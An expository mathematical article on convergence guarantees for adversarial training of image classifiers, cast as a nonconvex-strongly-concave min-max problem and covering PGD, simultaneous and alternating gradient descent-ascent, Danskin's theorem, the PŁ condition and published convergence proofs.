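# Convergence guarantees for adversarial training as a nonconvex-strongly-concave min-max problem

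## Adversarial training written as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is a way to train a machine-learning model to predict accurately even when someone tampers slightly with its inputs. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture's pixels and output a label such as "cat" or "truck". These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on slightly altered ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a simple attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In adversarial training, the network learns from images altered in the most damaging ways that the training procedure can find.

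Adversarial training combines two opposed searches, one for the input alteration that most increases the network's loss and one for the network with the lowest loss under that alteration. Theorems in optimization theory establish when simple gradient methods make progress on such problems, but applying them requires an exact statement of the objective.

### The objective

Take a classifier with parameters θ, the weights that training adjusts, and n training images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss. In adversarial training, an adversary first adds a perturbation δᵢ to each image, of size at most r:

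    minimize over θ:   (1/n) Σᵢ  max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r  of  L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The size of a perturbation is usually the largest change to any single pixel. With r = 8 on the common 0-to-255 scale, each pixel may move up or down by at most 8 levels. The survey *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the objective this way, as a sum over training examples, while Mądry and colleagues use the expected value over the whole data distribution.

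Now write δ for all the perturbations together and f(θ, δ) for the average loss on the perturbed images. Each δᵢ affects only its own image's term, so maximizing the average gives the same result as maximizing every term separately. The worst-case loss is

    Φ(θ) = max over allowed δ of f(θ, δ)

and adversarial training tries to minimize Φ. The inner problem is the maximization over δ for a fixed θ, which amounts to attacking a given network. The outer problem is the minimization of Φ over θ. The appeal of this formulation is that a small Φ is a guarantee against every allowed perturbation, including ones that nobody has yet thought to try.

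### Training with projected gradient ascent

For a neural network, no formula solves the inner problem, and the loss has many separate peaks as the pixels vary. Mądry and colleagues therefore approximate the maximum with projected gradient ascent, or PGD. A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each variable. The gradient of δ² is 2δ, so at δ = 3 a tiny increase in δ raises δ² by about six times that increase. One round of PGD adversarial training runs as follows.

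1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation within the allowed set.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of each slope matters here.
4. Project: if a pixel now lies more than r from its original value, put it back at the nearest allowed value.
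5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
6. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and move θ one step in the opposite direction.

On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven ascent steps of size 2 with r = 8. On the handwritten digits they used 40 steps of size 0.01 with r = 0.3. Seven ascent steps and one descent step take eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

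The update in step 6 treats the worst perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this under conditions set out in the next section, including that f is differentiable in θ. Mądry and colleagues concede that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions and that PGD finds only approximate maximizers. They rely instead on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell consistently during training.

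### Three update schemes

Convergence theorems apply to simplified versions of this procedure. Let η_θ be the size of a descent step on θ and η_δ the size of an ascent step on δ, with ratio ρ = η_δ/η_θ. The gradients of f with respect to θ and δ are ∇_θ f and ∇_δ f, and P is the projection onto the set of allowed perturbations.

    MULTI-STEP ASCENT
    for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
        δ ← a random allowed point, or the δ of the last round
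        repeat K times:
            δ ← P( δ + η_δ ∇_δ f(θ_t, δ) )
        θ_{t+1} ← θ_t − η_θ ∇_θ f(θ_t, δ)

    SIMULTANEOUS GDA
    for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
        θ_{t+1} ← θ_t − η_θ ∇_θ f(θ_t, δ_t)
        δ_{t+1} ← P( δ_t + η_δ ∇_δ f(θ_t, δ_t) )

    ALTERNATING GDA
    for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
        θ_{t+1} ← θ_t − η_θ ∇_θ f(θ_t, δ_t)
        δ_{t+1} ← P( δ_t + η_δ ∇_δ f(θ_{t+1}, δ_t) )

The two versions of gradient descent-ascent (GDA) differ only in the θ at which they compute the ascent step. Alternating GDA uses the new θ, while simultaneous GDA uses the old one. In *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that practitioners commonly use alternating updates, but most theory covers simultaneous updates because they are easier to analyze.

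PGD adversarial training is multi-step ascent with a random restart, using the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient. The restart matters for comparisons with theory because both GDA schemes carry δ over from one round to the next. Applying them literally to images would require storing a current perturbation for every image in the training set. One ascent step can suffice in these schemes only because it improves on a δ that is already fairly good.

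### The conditions in the theorems

A function is *smooth* with constant ℓ if its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. For example, h(δ) = cos δ − δ² has slope −2δ − sin δ and second derivative −2 − cos δ, which always lies between −3 and −1. The slope therefore never changes faster than 3 per unit of δ, so h is smooth with ℓ = 3. The function |δ| is not smooth for any ℓ, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

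A function is *concave* if a straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, as with −δ². It is *convex* if the line never falls below the graph, as with δ². A linear function is both. A function is *strongly concave* with constant μ > 0 if it remains concave after adding (μ/2)δ². In one variable, this means the second derivative is at most −μ everywhere, so h is strongly concave with μ = 1. The function −δ⁴ is concave but not strongly concave, because its second derivative is 0 at δ = 0.

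The *condition number* κ = ℓ/μ is the ratio of the largest possible curvature to the smallest. For h it is 3. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that smoothness limits the safe step size. Strong concavity keeps the slope from becoming too small far from the peak. On h, each ascent step of size 1/ℓ cuts the distance to the peak by at least a third. In general, each step is guaranteed to cut the distance by a fraction 1/κ, so at κ = 1,000 a step might remove only a thousandth of the remaining distance.

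In a *nonconvex-strongly-concave* (NC-SC) problem, f is smooth in θ and δ jointly. It need not be convex in θ, but it must be μ-strongly concave in δ, with the same μ for every θ. Strong concavity is a demanding condition for a classifier, because the loss must curve downward in the pixels for every network that training might pass through.

The goal in such a problem is to find an *ε-stationary point*, a θ at which the gradient of Φ has norm at most ε. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, adopt this definition because finding the global minimum of a nonconvex Φ is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. For example, let Φ(θ) = θ⁴/4 + θ³/3 − θ². Its slope, θ(θ − 1)(θ + 2), is zero at the global minimum θ = −2, where Φ ≈ −2.67, at a local maximum θ = 0, and at a local minimum θ = 1, where Φ ≈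 −0.42. All three points are stationary, and θ = 1.003 is ε-stationary for ε = 0.01 because the slope there is about 0.009.

### Who moves first

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) describes adversarial training as a sequential game in which the first player picks a classifier, and the second sees it and then picks the noise. If the order is reversed, so that the adversary commits to its perturbations first and the network then trains on the altered data, the result is data poisoning, which Razaviyayn and colleagues write as a max-min problem.

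When f is convex in θ and concave in δ, a classical minimax theorem makes the two orders equal in value, given mild conditions on the allowed sets. Without convexity in θ the equality can fail badly, even if f is strongly concave in δ. An example from Jin and colleagues shows this:

    f(θ, δ) = −θ² + 5θδ − δ²

For a given θ, the adversary's best reply is δ = 2.5θ, which gives Φ(θ) = 5.25θ², with a minimum of 0 at θ = 0. If the adversary goes first, the value is minus infinity, because whatever δ it picks, the term −θ² lets the other player push f down without limit by choosing ever larger θ.

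The same function shows why the theorems measure progress by Φ. The minimum of Φ is at θ = 0, where the maximizing δ is 0 and the loss is 0. Moving to θ = 0.1 changes the maximizing δ to 0.25 and raises the loss to 0.0525. But if δ stays fixed at 0, any change in θ lowers f, so an equilibrium test that holds each player's choice fixed while varying the other's would reject this solution.

### Why convergence needs a proof

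Gradient descent on a single smooth function has a simple safeguard: with a small enough step, the function never goes up. GDA has no such safeguard, because the descent step pushes f down while the ascent step pushes it up. The standard illustration is f(θ, δ) = θδ with no limit on either variable. Both gradients vanish only at θ = δ = 0. The slope in θ is δ and the slope in δ is θ, so with equal step sizes η the simultaneous update is

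    θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η δ_t
    δ_{t+1} = δ_t + η θ_t

Starting from θ = 1, δ = 0 with η = 0.5, three steps of each GDA scheme give the following.

| Step | Simultaneous (θ, δ) | θ² + δ² | Alternating (θ, δ) | θ² + δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | 1.563 | (0.75, 0.875) | 1.328 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.375) | 1.953 | (0.3125, 1.031) | 1.161 |

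The simultaneous iterates circle the origin and move away from it. Squaring the two updates and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves exactly (1 + η²)(θ² + δ²), so the squared distance from the origin grows at every step, however small η is. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves this identity. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step and doubles about every 70 steps.

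Alternating updates behave better but still do not converge. The quantity θ² + δ² − ηθδ stays constant from step to step (it equals 1 in every alternating row of the table), so for η below 2 the iterates remain bounded and keep moving around an ellipse.

The function θδ is linear in δ, so it lies outside the NC-SC class, but strong concavity alone does not guarantee convergence. On −θ² + 5θδ − δ², which is strongly concave in δ, simultaneous GDA with equal steps also spirals outward at every step size. With a larger ascent step (η_θ = 0.05 and ρ = 4), the iterates spiral in to the solution. Convergence proofs therefore have to specify the step sizes as well as the shape of f.

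### What a convergence theorem guarantees

A typical theorem for NC-SC problems fixes a tolerance ε and gives a number of updates T, depending on ε, κ and the starting point, within which at least one GDA iterate is an ε-stationary point of Φ. The proof bounds the average squared gradient norm over the run, and at least one iterate must be as good as the average. If the average is 0.01, some θ_t has a gradient of norm 0.1 or less, but the bound does not show which one. Lin and colleagues therefore return an iterate drawn at random from the run, and they state that the last one need not be ε-stationary. They add that δ may still be changing substantially when θ is already close to stationary.

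Lin and colleagues also say that any stationary point of Φ "corresponds precisely to a robust classifier". This is a stronger claim than they prove. A stationary point can be a shallow local minimum or even a local maximum, as in the polynomial above, and Φ need not be small there. In practice, adversarial training can end at a useless model. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks could produce accurate classifiers.

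When Φ is defined on a training set, a small gradient of Φ concerns only those n images and the perturbations allowed around them. Even when all its assumptions hold, a convergence theorem does not guarantee that the network will also resist attacks on new images. That guarantee would need a separate statistical argument.

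## What smoothness and strong concavity imply about the worst-case loss

Gradient descent on the worst-case loss Φ needs a gradient of Φ at every θ. It also needs a limit on how fast that gradient changes, because the limit determines the safe step size. A maximum over δ may have neither, even when f itself is smooth, but strong concavity in δ provides both. Lin and colleagues prove three facts for any f that is ℓ-smooth and μ-strongly concave in δ, when the set of allowed perturbations is convex and bounded:

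1. Each θ has exactly one maximizer δ*(θ), and it is κ-Lipschitz in θ, meaning that it moves at most κ times as far as θ does.
2. Φ is differentiable, and its gradient is ∇Φ(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ*(θ)).
3. Φ is smooth with constant ℓ(1 + κ).

A limit of r on the change to each pixel gives a convex and bounded set, so the usual constraint in adversarial training qualifies.

### How far the worst perturbation can move

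The worst-case perturbation for each θ is unique. If two different perturbations both attained the maximum, their midpoint would also be allowed, because the set of allowed perturbations is convex. A strongly concave function is higher at the midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, so the loss at the midpoint would exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

For the Lipschitz bound, let θ₁ and θ₂ be two parameter values with maximizers δ₁ and δ₂, and let d = δ₂ − δ₁. The inner product ∇_δ f · d is the rate at which f rises in the direction d.

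    (a)  ∇_δ f(θ₁, δ₁) · d ≤ 0
    (b)  ∇_δ f(θ₂, δ₂) · d ≥ 0
    (c)  [∇_δ f(θ₁, δ₁) − ∇_δ f(θ₁, δ₂)] · d ≥ μ‖d‖²

    Together:
    μ‖d‖² ≤ [∇_δ f(θ₂, δ₂) − ∇_δ f(θ₁, δ₂)] · d ≤ ℓ ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ‖d‖

Line (a) holds because δ₁ is the best reply to θ₁, so a small move towards δ₂ cannot raise the loss. Line (b) is the same statement for δ₂. Both use the convexity of the allowed set, which keeps the small move inside the set, and both hold even when a maximizer lies on the boundary. Line (c) is strong concavity. The last inequality uses smoothness, which limits how much the gradient in δ can change when θ changes. Dividing by μ‖d‖ gives ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖ ≤ κ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖. If f were only concave, the right side of (c) would be 0, and the argument would give no bound on d.

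### Danskin's theorem and the gradient of Φ

A change in θ affects Φ directly and also through the adversary's new choice of δ. Danskin's theorem shows that the indirect effect vanishes to first order when the maximizer is unique. To see why, move θ by a small amount h. The old maximizer is still available at θ + h, and the new one was already available at θ, so

    f(θ+h, δ*(θ)) − f(θ, δ*(θ))  ≤  Φ(θ+h) − Φ(θ)  ≤  f(θ+h, δ*(θ+h)) − f(θ, δ*(θ+h))

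In each outer expression, θ changes while δ stays fixed. The two fixed values of δ differ by at most κ‖h‖ by the Lipschitz bound, so both expressions have the same slope, ∇_θ f(θ, δ*(θ)), as h shrinks to zero. Φ lies between them, so it has that slope too.

When θ moves by a distance s, the maximizer δ*(θ) moves by at most κs, so the gradient ∇Φ(θ) = ∇_θ f(θ, δ*(θ)) changes by at most ℓ(s + κs). Φ is therefore smooth with constant ℓ(1 + κ), which Lin and colleagues often round up to 2κℓ, since κ is at least 1.

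We can check these bounds on the function −θ² + 5θδ − δ² from the previous section, which has ℓ = 7, μ = 2 and κ = 3.5. Its maximizer 2.5θ changes 2.5 times as fast as θ, within the bound of κ = 3.5. Substituting the maximizer into the θ-gradient −2θ + 5δ gives 10.5θ, which is the derivative of Φ(θ) = 5.25θ². The curvature of Φ is therefore 10.5, a third of the bound ℓ(1 + κ) = 31.5.

If an attack stops at some δ other than the exact maximizer δ*(θ), smoothness ensures that the gradient used to update the parameters, ∇_θ f(θ, δ), differs from ∇Φ(θ) by at most ℓ times the distance from δ to δ*(θ). A later section examines whether network losses meet the concavity assumption.

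In adversarial training, these facts are best applied to one image at a time. If the loss on each image is ℓ-smooth and μ-strongly concave in that image's perturbation, then each image's worst-case loss is ℓ(1 + κ)-smooth, and so is their average. Treating all n perturbations as a single δ gives a much worse bound, because averaging divides the curvature in each δᵢ by n.

### A kink, and what it costs to remove it

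Let f(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1. The adversary picks δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when θ is negative, so Φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer. The maximizer and the slope of Φ both jump from −1 to 1 as θ increases through zero. Gradient descent on Φ from θ = 0.05 with a fixed step size of 0.1 alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 forever.

Now subtract μδ²/2, which makes the function μ-strongly concave in δ. The maximizer becomes θ/μ when |θ| ≤ μ, and stays at 1 or −1 otherwise. The worst-case loss becomes

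    θ²/(2μ)       for |θ| ≤ μ
    |θ| − μ/2     for |θ| > μ

With μ = 0.1, some values are:

| θ | Worst-case loss without the penalty | With the penalty | Maximizer with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1 |

The V is now a parabola near zero, with curvature 1/μ = 10, and the same descent step from θ = 0.05 with step size 0.1 lands exactly on the minimum. The penalized function has ℓ ≈ 1.05 and κ ≈ 10.5, so the general bound ℓ(1 + κ) is about 12.1, which is nearly tight against the actual curvature of 10.

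The penalty changes the objective by at most μ/2 = 0.05, because δ² never exceeds 1. Reducing this error tenfold requires μ = 0.01, which raises the curvature to 100 and makes the descent steps about ten times shorter. In this example the largest error times the largest curvature is always ½, so reducing the error increases the curvature.

*Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) uses the same technique for any f that is concave in δ. The penalty weight shrinks in proportion to the tolerance ε, so the smoothness constant of the penalized Φ grows like 1/ε. The paper's bound on the number of descent steps is of order ε⁻³, compared with ε⁻² when μ is fixed in advance.

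They also tested the penalty on a fairness problem, training a network to classify three kinds of clothing while minimizing the largest of the three category losses. The inner maximization weights the three losses, and the objective is linear in those weights, so Φ can have a kink where two categories tie for the largest loss. Over 50 runs of gradient descent, a penalty of 0.1 raised the average number of correct answers in the worst category from 750.0 to 755.7 out of 1,000. This gain is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was 15 to 19. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes, and random batches of data, the average rose from 711.6 to 734.3, so the penalty did not hurt accuracy in this experiment and helped more when the gradients were noisy.

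### Concavity alone and the Moreau envelope

If f is concave in δ but not strongly concave, Φ can have kinks, but they can only point downward, as in |θ|. Because f is smooth, it cannot curve downward in θ faster than ℓ, so adding (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex in θ for every fixed δ. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so Φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex too, which means Φ is *ℓ-weakly convex*. This argument doesn't use concavity in δ, so it holds for any smooth f. Concavity matters because it lets gradient ascent solve the inner problem.

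At a kink, a *subgradient* replaces the gradient. For a convex function, it is the slope of any line that touches the graph at that point and lies on or below it elsewhere. For |θ| at zero, the subgradients are all the numbers from −1 to 1. For a weakly convex Φ, the subgradients at θ are those of the convex function Φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖², minus ℓθ. Lin and colleagues show that ∇_θ f(θ, δ) is a subgradient of Φ for every maximizer δ, so part of Danskin's theorem still holds.

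Subgradients alone make a poor measure of progress. For |θ|, every point except zero has slope 1 or −1, so θ = 0.000001 fails the test for any ε below 1. An approximate solution would be as hard to find as an exact one. Lin and colleagues therefore use the *Moreau envelope* of Φ, which for a parameter λ > 0 is

    Φ_λ(θ) = min over w of [ Φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / (2λ) ]

The bracketed expression adds to Φ(w) a penalty that grows with the distance from w to θ. With λ = 1/(2ℓ), the penalty is strong enough to make the expression strongly convex, so it has a single minimizer w*. The envelope is then differentiable, with gradient 2ℓ(θ − w*). When the inner problem is concave but not strongly concave, θ is called ε-stationary if this gradient has norm at most ε. In that case w* lies within ε/(2ℓ) of θ, and Φ has a subgradient of norm at most ε at w*.

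For θδ with δ in [−1, 1], ℓ is 1 and λ is ½. The envelope of |θ| is θ² for |θ| ≤ ½ and |θ| − ¼ otherwise. Its gradient at θ = 0.005 is 0.01, so that point is 0.01-stationary, although |θ| has slope 1 there. This kind of stationarity therefore guarantees that a nearly stationary point of Φ is close to θ, but Φ may still be steep at θ.

With λ = 0.1, the envelope of |θ| equals the penalized loss in the table. However, the penalty changes the problem that the algorithm solves, while the envelope is only used to measure progress on the original Φ.

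The example also contradicts two claims in the original paper by Lin and colleagues, that this envelope is ℓ-smooth and that it is strongly convex. Here its curvature reaches 2 when ℓ is 1, and its sides are straight. The expanded version, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, drops the strong convexity claim but keeps the smoothness constant ℓ, which should be 2ℓ. The definition of stationarity doesn't depend on either claim.

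### The PŁ condition

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition relaxes strong concavity in another way. It applies when δ has no constraints, and it requires

    ‖∇_δ f(θ, δ)‖² ≥ 2μ [ Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ) ]    for every θ and δ

Under this condition, the loss must have a large slope wherever it is far below its maximum. Gradient ascent therefore cannot stall at a local maximum that is not global, because the gradient is zero only where the loss equals its maximum. Every μ-strongly concave function satisfies the condition with the same μ, but some nonconcave functions also satisfy it. For example, −δ² − 3 sin²δ meets the condition with μ = 0.17, although it curves upward around δ = π/2.

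Under the PŁ condition, the maximizer need not be unique. With two perturbation variables, let f = θ(δ₁ + δ₂) − (δ₁ + δ₂)²/2. This function satisfies the condition with μ = 2, and every point on the line δ₁ + δ₂ = θ is a maximizer, but Φ(θ) = θ²/2 is still smooth. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Under the PŁ condition, ∇_θ f has the same value at every maximizer, and that value is ∇Φ(θ).

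The proof replaces the distance between two maximizers with the distance to the nearest maximizer. At a maximizer for θ₁, the gradient in δ is zero. If θ₁ changes to θ₂, a distance s away, the gradient at the same δ has norm at most ℓs, so the PŁ condition limits the shortfall from the new maximum to ℓ²s²/(2μ). The condition also makes the shortfall at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the nearest maximizer. That distance is therefore at most κs, and Φ again has smoothness constant ℓ(1 + κ). Nouiehed and colleagues bound the distance by half as much because their lower bound on the shortfall has a constant four times too big. The function θδ − μδ²/2 with unrestricted δ is a counterexample to their distance bound, since its maximizer θ/μ moves twice as fast as the bound allows. *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (Yang, Orvieto and colleagues,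 2021) uses the constant 2κℓ for Φ, which is consistent with the corrected bound.

The condition is still restrictive. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, study infinitely differentiable functions that satisfy it on the whole space. They prove that the shortfall Φ(θ) − f(θ, δ) must be a sum of squares ‖φ(δ)‖², where the derivative of φ has full rank everywhere. The maximizers therefore form one connected set, so there cannot be two isolated worst perturbations.

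Yang and colleagues motivate the condition partly with results on overparameterized neural networks, which have more weights than they need to fit their data. Those results concern the training loss as a function of the weights, so they do not establish the condition in δ.

Constraints on δ create a further difficulty. Both Nouiehed and colleagues and Yang and colleagues let δ range over the whole space, whereas adversarial training limits it to a small set. At a constrained maximizer the gradient in δ need not be zero, so the argument above fails at its first step. The following function shows what can go wrong:

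    f(θ, δ₁, δ₂) = −(δ₂ + 3 − δ₁² − θδ₁)²

On the whole plane, the loss satisfies the PŁ condition with μ = 2, and the worst-case loss Φ(θ) is 0 for every θ. If both perturbation variables are restricted to [−1, 1], the worst-case loss for |θ| ≤ 1 becomes −(1 − |θ|)², which has a kink at θ = 0, where the corners (−1, −1) and (1, −1) are both maximizers. At θ = 0.5, the maximum is −0.25, at the corner (1, −1), but projected ascent that starts at (−1, −1) stays there, with a loss of −2.25. If the loss were strongly concave in the perturbation, a convex constraint could not create a kink or keep projected ascent from reaching the maximum.

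### Stationarity of Φ and stationarity of the pair

Checking the gradient of Φ requires the exact maximizer, which a training run does not have. Many papers therefore test the pair (θ, δ) instead, using quantities that an algorithm can compute. The pair is ε-stationary if

    ‖∇_θ f(θ, δ)‖ ≤ ε    and    ℓ ‖P(δ + ∇_δ f(θ, δ)/ℓ) − δ‖ ≤ ε

In the second test, one projected ascent step of size 1/ℓ must barely move δ. If δ is unconstrained, the test reduces to ‖∇_δ f(θ, δ)‖ ≤ ε.

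Under strong concavity, Proposition 4.11 of Lin and colleagues relates stationarity of θ for Φ to stationarity of the pair (θ, δ). If θ is ε-stationary for Φ, about κ log(1/ε) ascent steps find a δ that makes the pair stationary to within a constant times ε. In the other direction, the pair must be (ε/κ)-stationary to guarantee that θ is stationary for Φ to within a constant times ε. The factor κ arises because each ascent step is guaranteed to remove only a fraction 1/κ of the distance to the maximizer. If a step moves δ by s, the maximizer can be as far away as κs, so the gradient error can be as large as ℓκs.

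This loss occurs in the penalized example with μ = 0.1. At θ = 0.01 and δ = 0, the θ-gradient is 0 and the δ-gradient is 0.01, so the pair is 0.01-stationary. The gradient of Φ is θ/μ = 0.1, which is ten times larger. Under the PŁ condition, Yang and colleagues need a tolerance of only ε/√κ for the δ-gradient and ε for the θ-gradient, but their conversion takes about κ log κ more gradient steps and moves θ to a new point.

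The gap between stationarity of the pair and stationarity of θ is wider under concavity alone than under strong concavity. By Proposition 4.12, a pair must be stationary to about ε² to guarantee that θ is stationary to about ε in the Moreau sense. Ignoring constants, a target of 0.01 for Φ therefore requires about 0.0001 for the pair. Converting a stationary point of Φ into a stationary pair takes on the order of ε⁻² additional gradient computations.

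Ostrovskii, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2020), in *Efficient Search of First-Order Nash Equilibria in Nonconvex-Concave Smooth Min-Max Problems*, questioned this proposition for constrained δ, the case that matters in adversarial training. A projected step can be short just because δ is close to the boundary. Suppose ℓ = 1, the loss rises with slope 100 in δ, and δ is 0.001 below its upper limit. The step moves δ by only 0.001, but the loss is 0.1 below its maximum.

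In the 2025 version, Lin and colleagues acknowledge an error in the proof and fix it by computing the θ-gradient after the projected step instead of before it. In the example, that step moves δ to its limit, where the loss is largest. They maintain that the proposition was correct, and the two definitions of a stationary pair do agree up to a factor of 2.

Ostrovskii and colleagues instead replace the length of the step with a measure of how much the loss could still rise:

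    √( 2ℓ · max over allowed δ′ of [ ∇_δ f(θ, δ) · (δ′ − δ) − (ℓ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖² ] )

In the same example, this measure is about 0.45, while the length of the step is 0.001. Lin and colleagues accept that this measure is strictly stronger than their own test when δ is constrained, and that it is still practical to compute.

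## Convergence proofs for simultaneous and alternating gradient descent-ascent

Gradient descent on Φ would need the exact worst perturbation δ*(θ) at every step, but GDA has only its current δ, and every change in θ shifts the maximizer δ has to approach. A convergence proof therefore has to show that δ stays close enough to δ*(θ), on average over the run, for ∇_θ f(θ, δ) to replace ∇Φ(θ).

Lin and colleagues gave such a proof in 2020 for NC-SC problems. Their algorithm is simultaneous GDA. Let Δ = Φ(θ₀) − min Φ be the initial excess of the worst-case loss, and let D be the largest distance between two allowed perturbations. The step sizes are

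    η_δ = 1/ℓ        η_θ = 1 / (16(κ + 1)²ℓ)

and the number of updates needed to find an ε-stationary point of Φ is at most of order

    (κ²ℓΔ + κℓ²D²) / ε²

For large κ, the leading term is κ²ε⁻². The step-size ratio ρ is 16(κ + 1)², so at κ = 100 the ascent step size is about 163,000 times the descent step size.

The theorem requires the conditions of the previous section and that Φ be bounded below. It adds little when the allowed set is tiny. If ℓD is at most ε, every allowed δ gives a θ-gradient within ε of ∇Φ, so the problem reduces to ordinary minimization of a smooth function.

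### Inexact descent on Φ

Write g_t for the gradient that GDA actually uses, ∇_θ f(θ_t, δ_t), and e_t for the squared tracking error ‖δ*(θ_t) − δ_t‖². Since Φ is smooth with constant at most 2κℓ, one descent step satisfies

    Φ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(θ_t) − η_θ ∇Φ(θ_t) · g_t + κℓη_θ² ‖g_t‖²

Smoothness of f limits the difference between g_t and ∇Φ(θ_t) to ℓ√e_t. Splitting g_t into the true gradient plus this error, and bounding the cross terms with 2ab ≤ a² + b², gives

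    Φ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Φ(θ_t) − (7/16) η_θ ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖² + (9/16) η_θ ℓ² e_t

The worst-case loss falls whenever the true gradient is large compared with the tracking error. It can rise in a round where δ is far from the inner maximizer, but the proof still holds.

### Contraction of the tracking error

The ascent step reduces the squared distance from δ_t to the old maximizer δ*(θ_t) by a factor of at least 1 − 1/κ. In the same round, the descent step moves the maximizer by at most κη_θ‖g_t‖, because δ* is κ-Lipschitz. To combine the two movements, Lin and colleagues use the inequality (a + b)² ≤ (1 + c)a² + (1 + 1/c)b² with c = 1/(2(κ − 1)). This choice of c gives up half of the contraction:

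    e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ)) e_t + 2κ³η_θ² ‖g_t‖²

The squared norm of g_t is at most 2‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖² + 2ℓ²e_t. With the small descent step above, the additional e_t term uses up less than half of the remaining contraction, so

    e_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 1/(4κ)) e_t + 4κ³η_θ² ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖²

### Adding the two inequalities

Any contribution to the tracking error decays by a factor of 1 − 1/(4κ) per round, so its total over all later rounds is at most 4κ times its initial size. The initial error e₀ is at most D². Summing over the run gives

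    ℓ² Σ e_t ≤ 4κℓ²D² + 16κ⁴ℓ²η_θ² Σ ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖²
             ≤ 4κℓ²D² + (1/16) Σ ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖²

The second line uses η_θ ≤ 1/(16κ²ℓ). Adding up the descent inequality and inserting this bound leaves

    (103/256) η_θ Σ ‖∇Φ(θ_t)‖² ≤ Δ + (9/4) η_θ κℓ²D²

Tracking errors thus reduce the original coefficient of 112/256 by only 9/256. Dividing by η_θ and by the number of rounds bounds the average squared gradient, which falls below ε² after the number of updates given in the theorem.

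The step-size ratio has two factors of κ because the maximizer can move κ times as far as θ, and each ascent step is only guaranteed to remove a fraction 1/κ of the lag. In a steady state, the lag can therefore be about κ²η_θ‖∇Φ‖, and the gradient error can be about ℓκ²η_θ‖∇Φ‖. For this error to be a small fraction of ‖∇Φ‖, η_θ must be well below 1/(κ²ℓ).

The randomly drawn output iterate has an expected squared gradient norm of at most ε², so its gradient norm exceeds 2ε with probability at most one quarter. Lin and colleagues observe that, instead of drawing an iterate at random, practitioners usually stop when the learning curve flattens, a rule the theorem does not cover.

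### Noisy gradients

Training on random batches replaces both gradients with noisy estimates. Lin and colleagues assume that each sample gives an unbiased estimate with variance at most σ², and that the algorithm averages M samples per round. They keep the same step sizes and set

    M = max{ 1, 26κσ²/ε² }

The number of rounds is still of the same order, so the total number of stochastic gradients is of order κ³ε⁻⁴. At κ = 100, ε = 0.1 and σ = 1, the formula gives 260,000 samples per round, about five times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10.

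The batch must be large because the ascent step is fixed. A noisy step of size 1/ℓ adds σ²/(ℓ²M) to the squared tracking error in each round. Each round removes only about 1/(4κ) of the accumulated error, so the noise builds up to 4κσ²/(ℓ²M), and running longer does not reduce it. Lin and colleagues state that their technique extends to M = 1 with complexity κ³ε⁻⁵, but they left open whether the extra factor of 1/ε was necessary.

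Adversarial training fits this noise model poorly because each image has its own perturbation. This causes no problem with exact gradients, since if every perturbation ascends on its own image's loss, a change of units cancels the factor 1/n from the averaging. But a random batch provides gradients for only a few of the n perturbations. An unbiased estimate of the full gradient in δ has to scale those gradients up, and in the same units its variance grows in proportion to n, so the constant σ² in the theorem depends on the size of the training set.

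### Concavity without strong concavity

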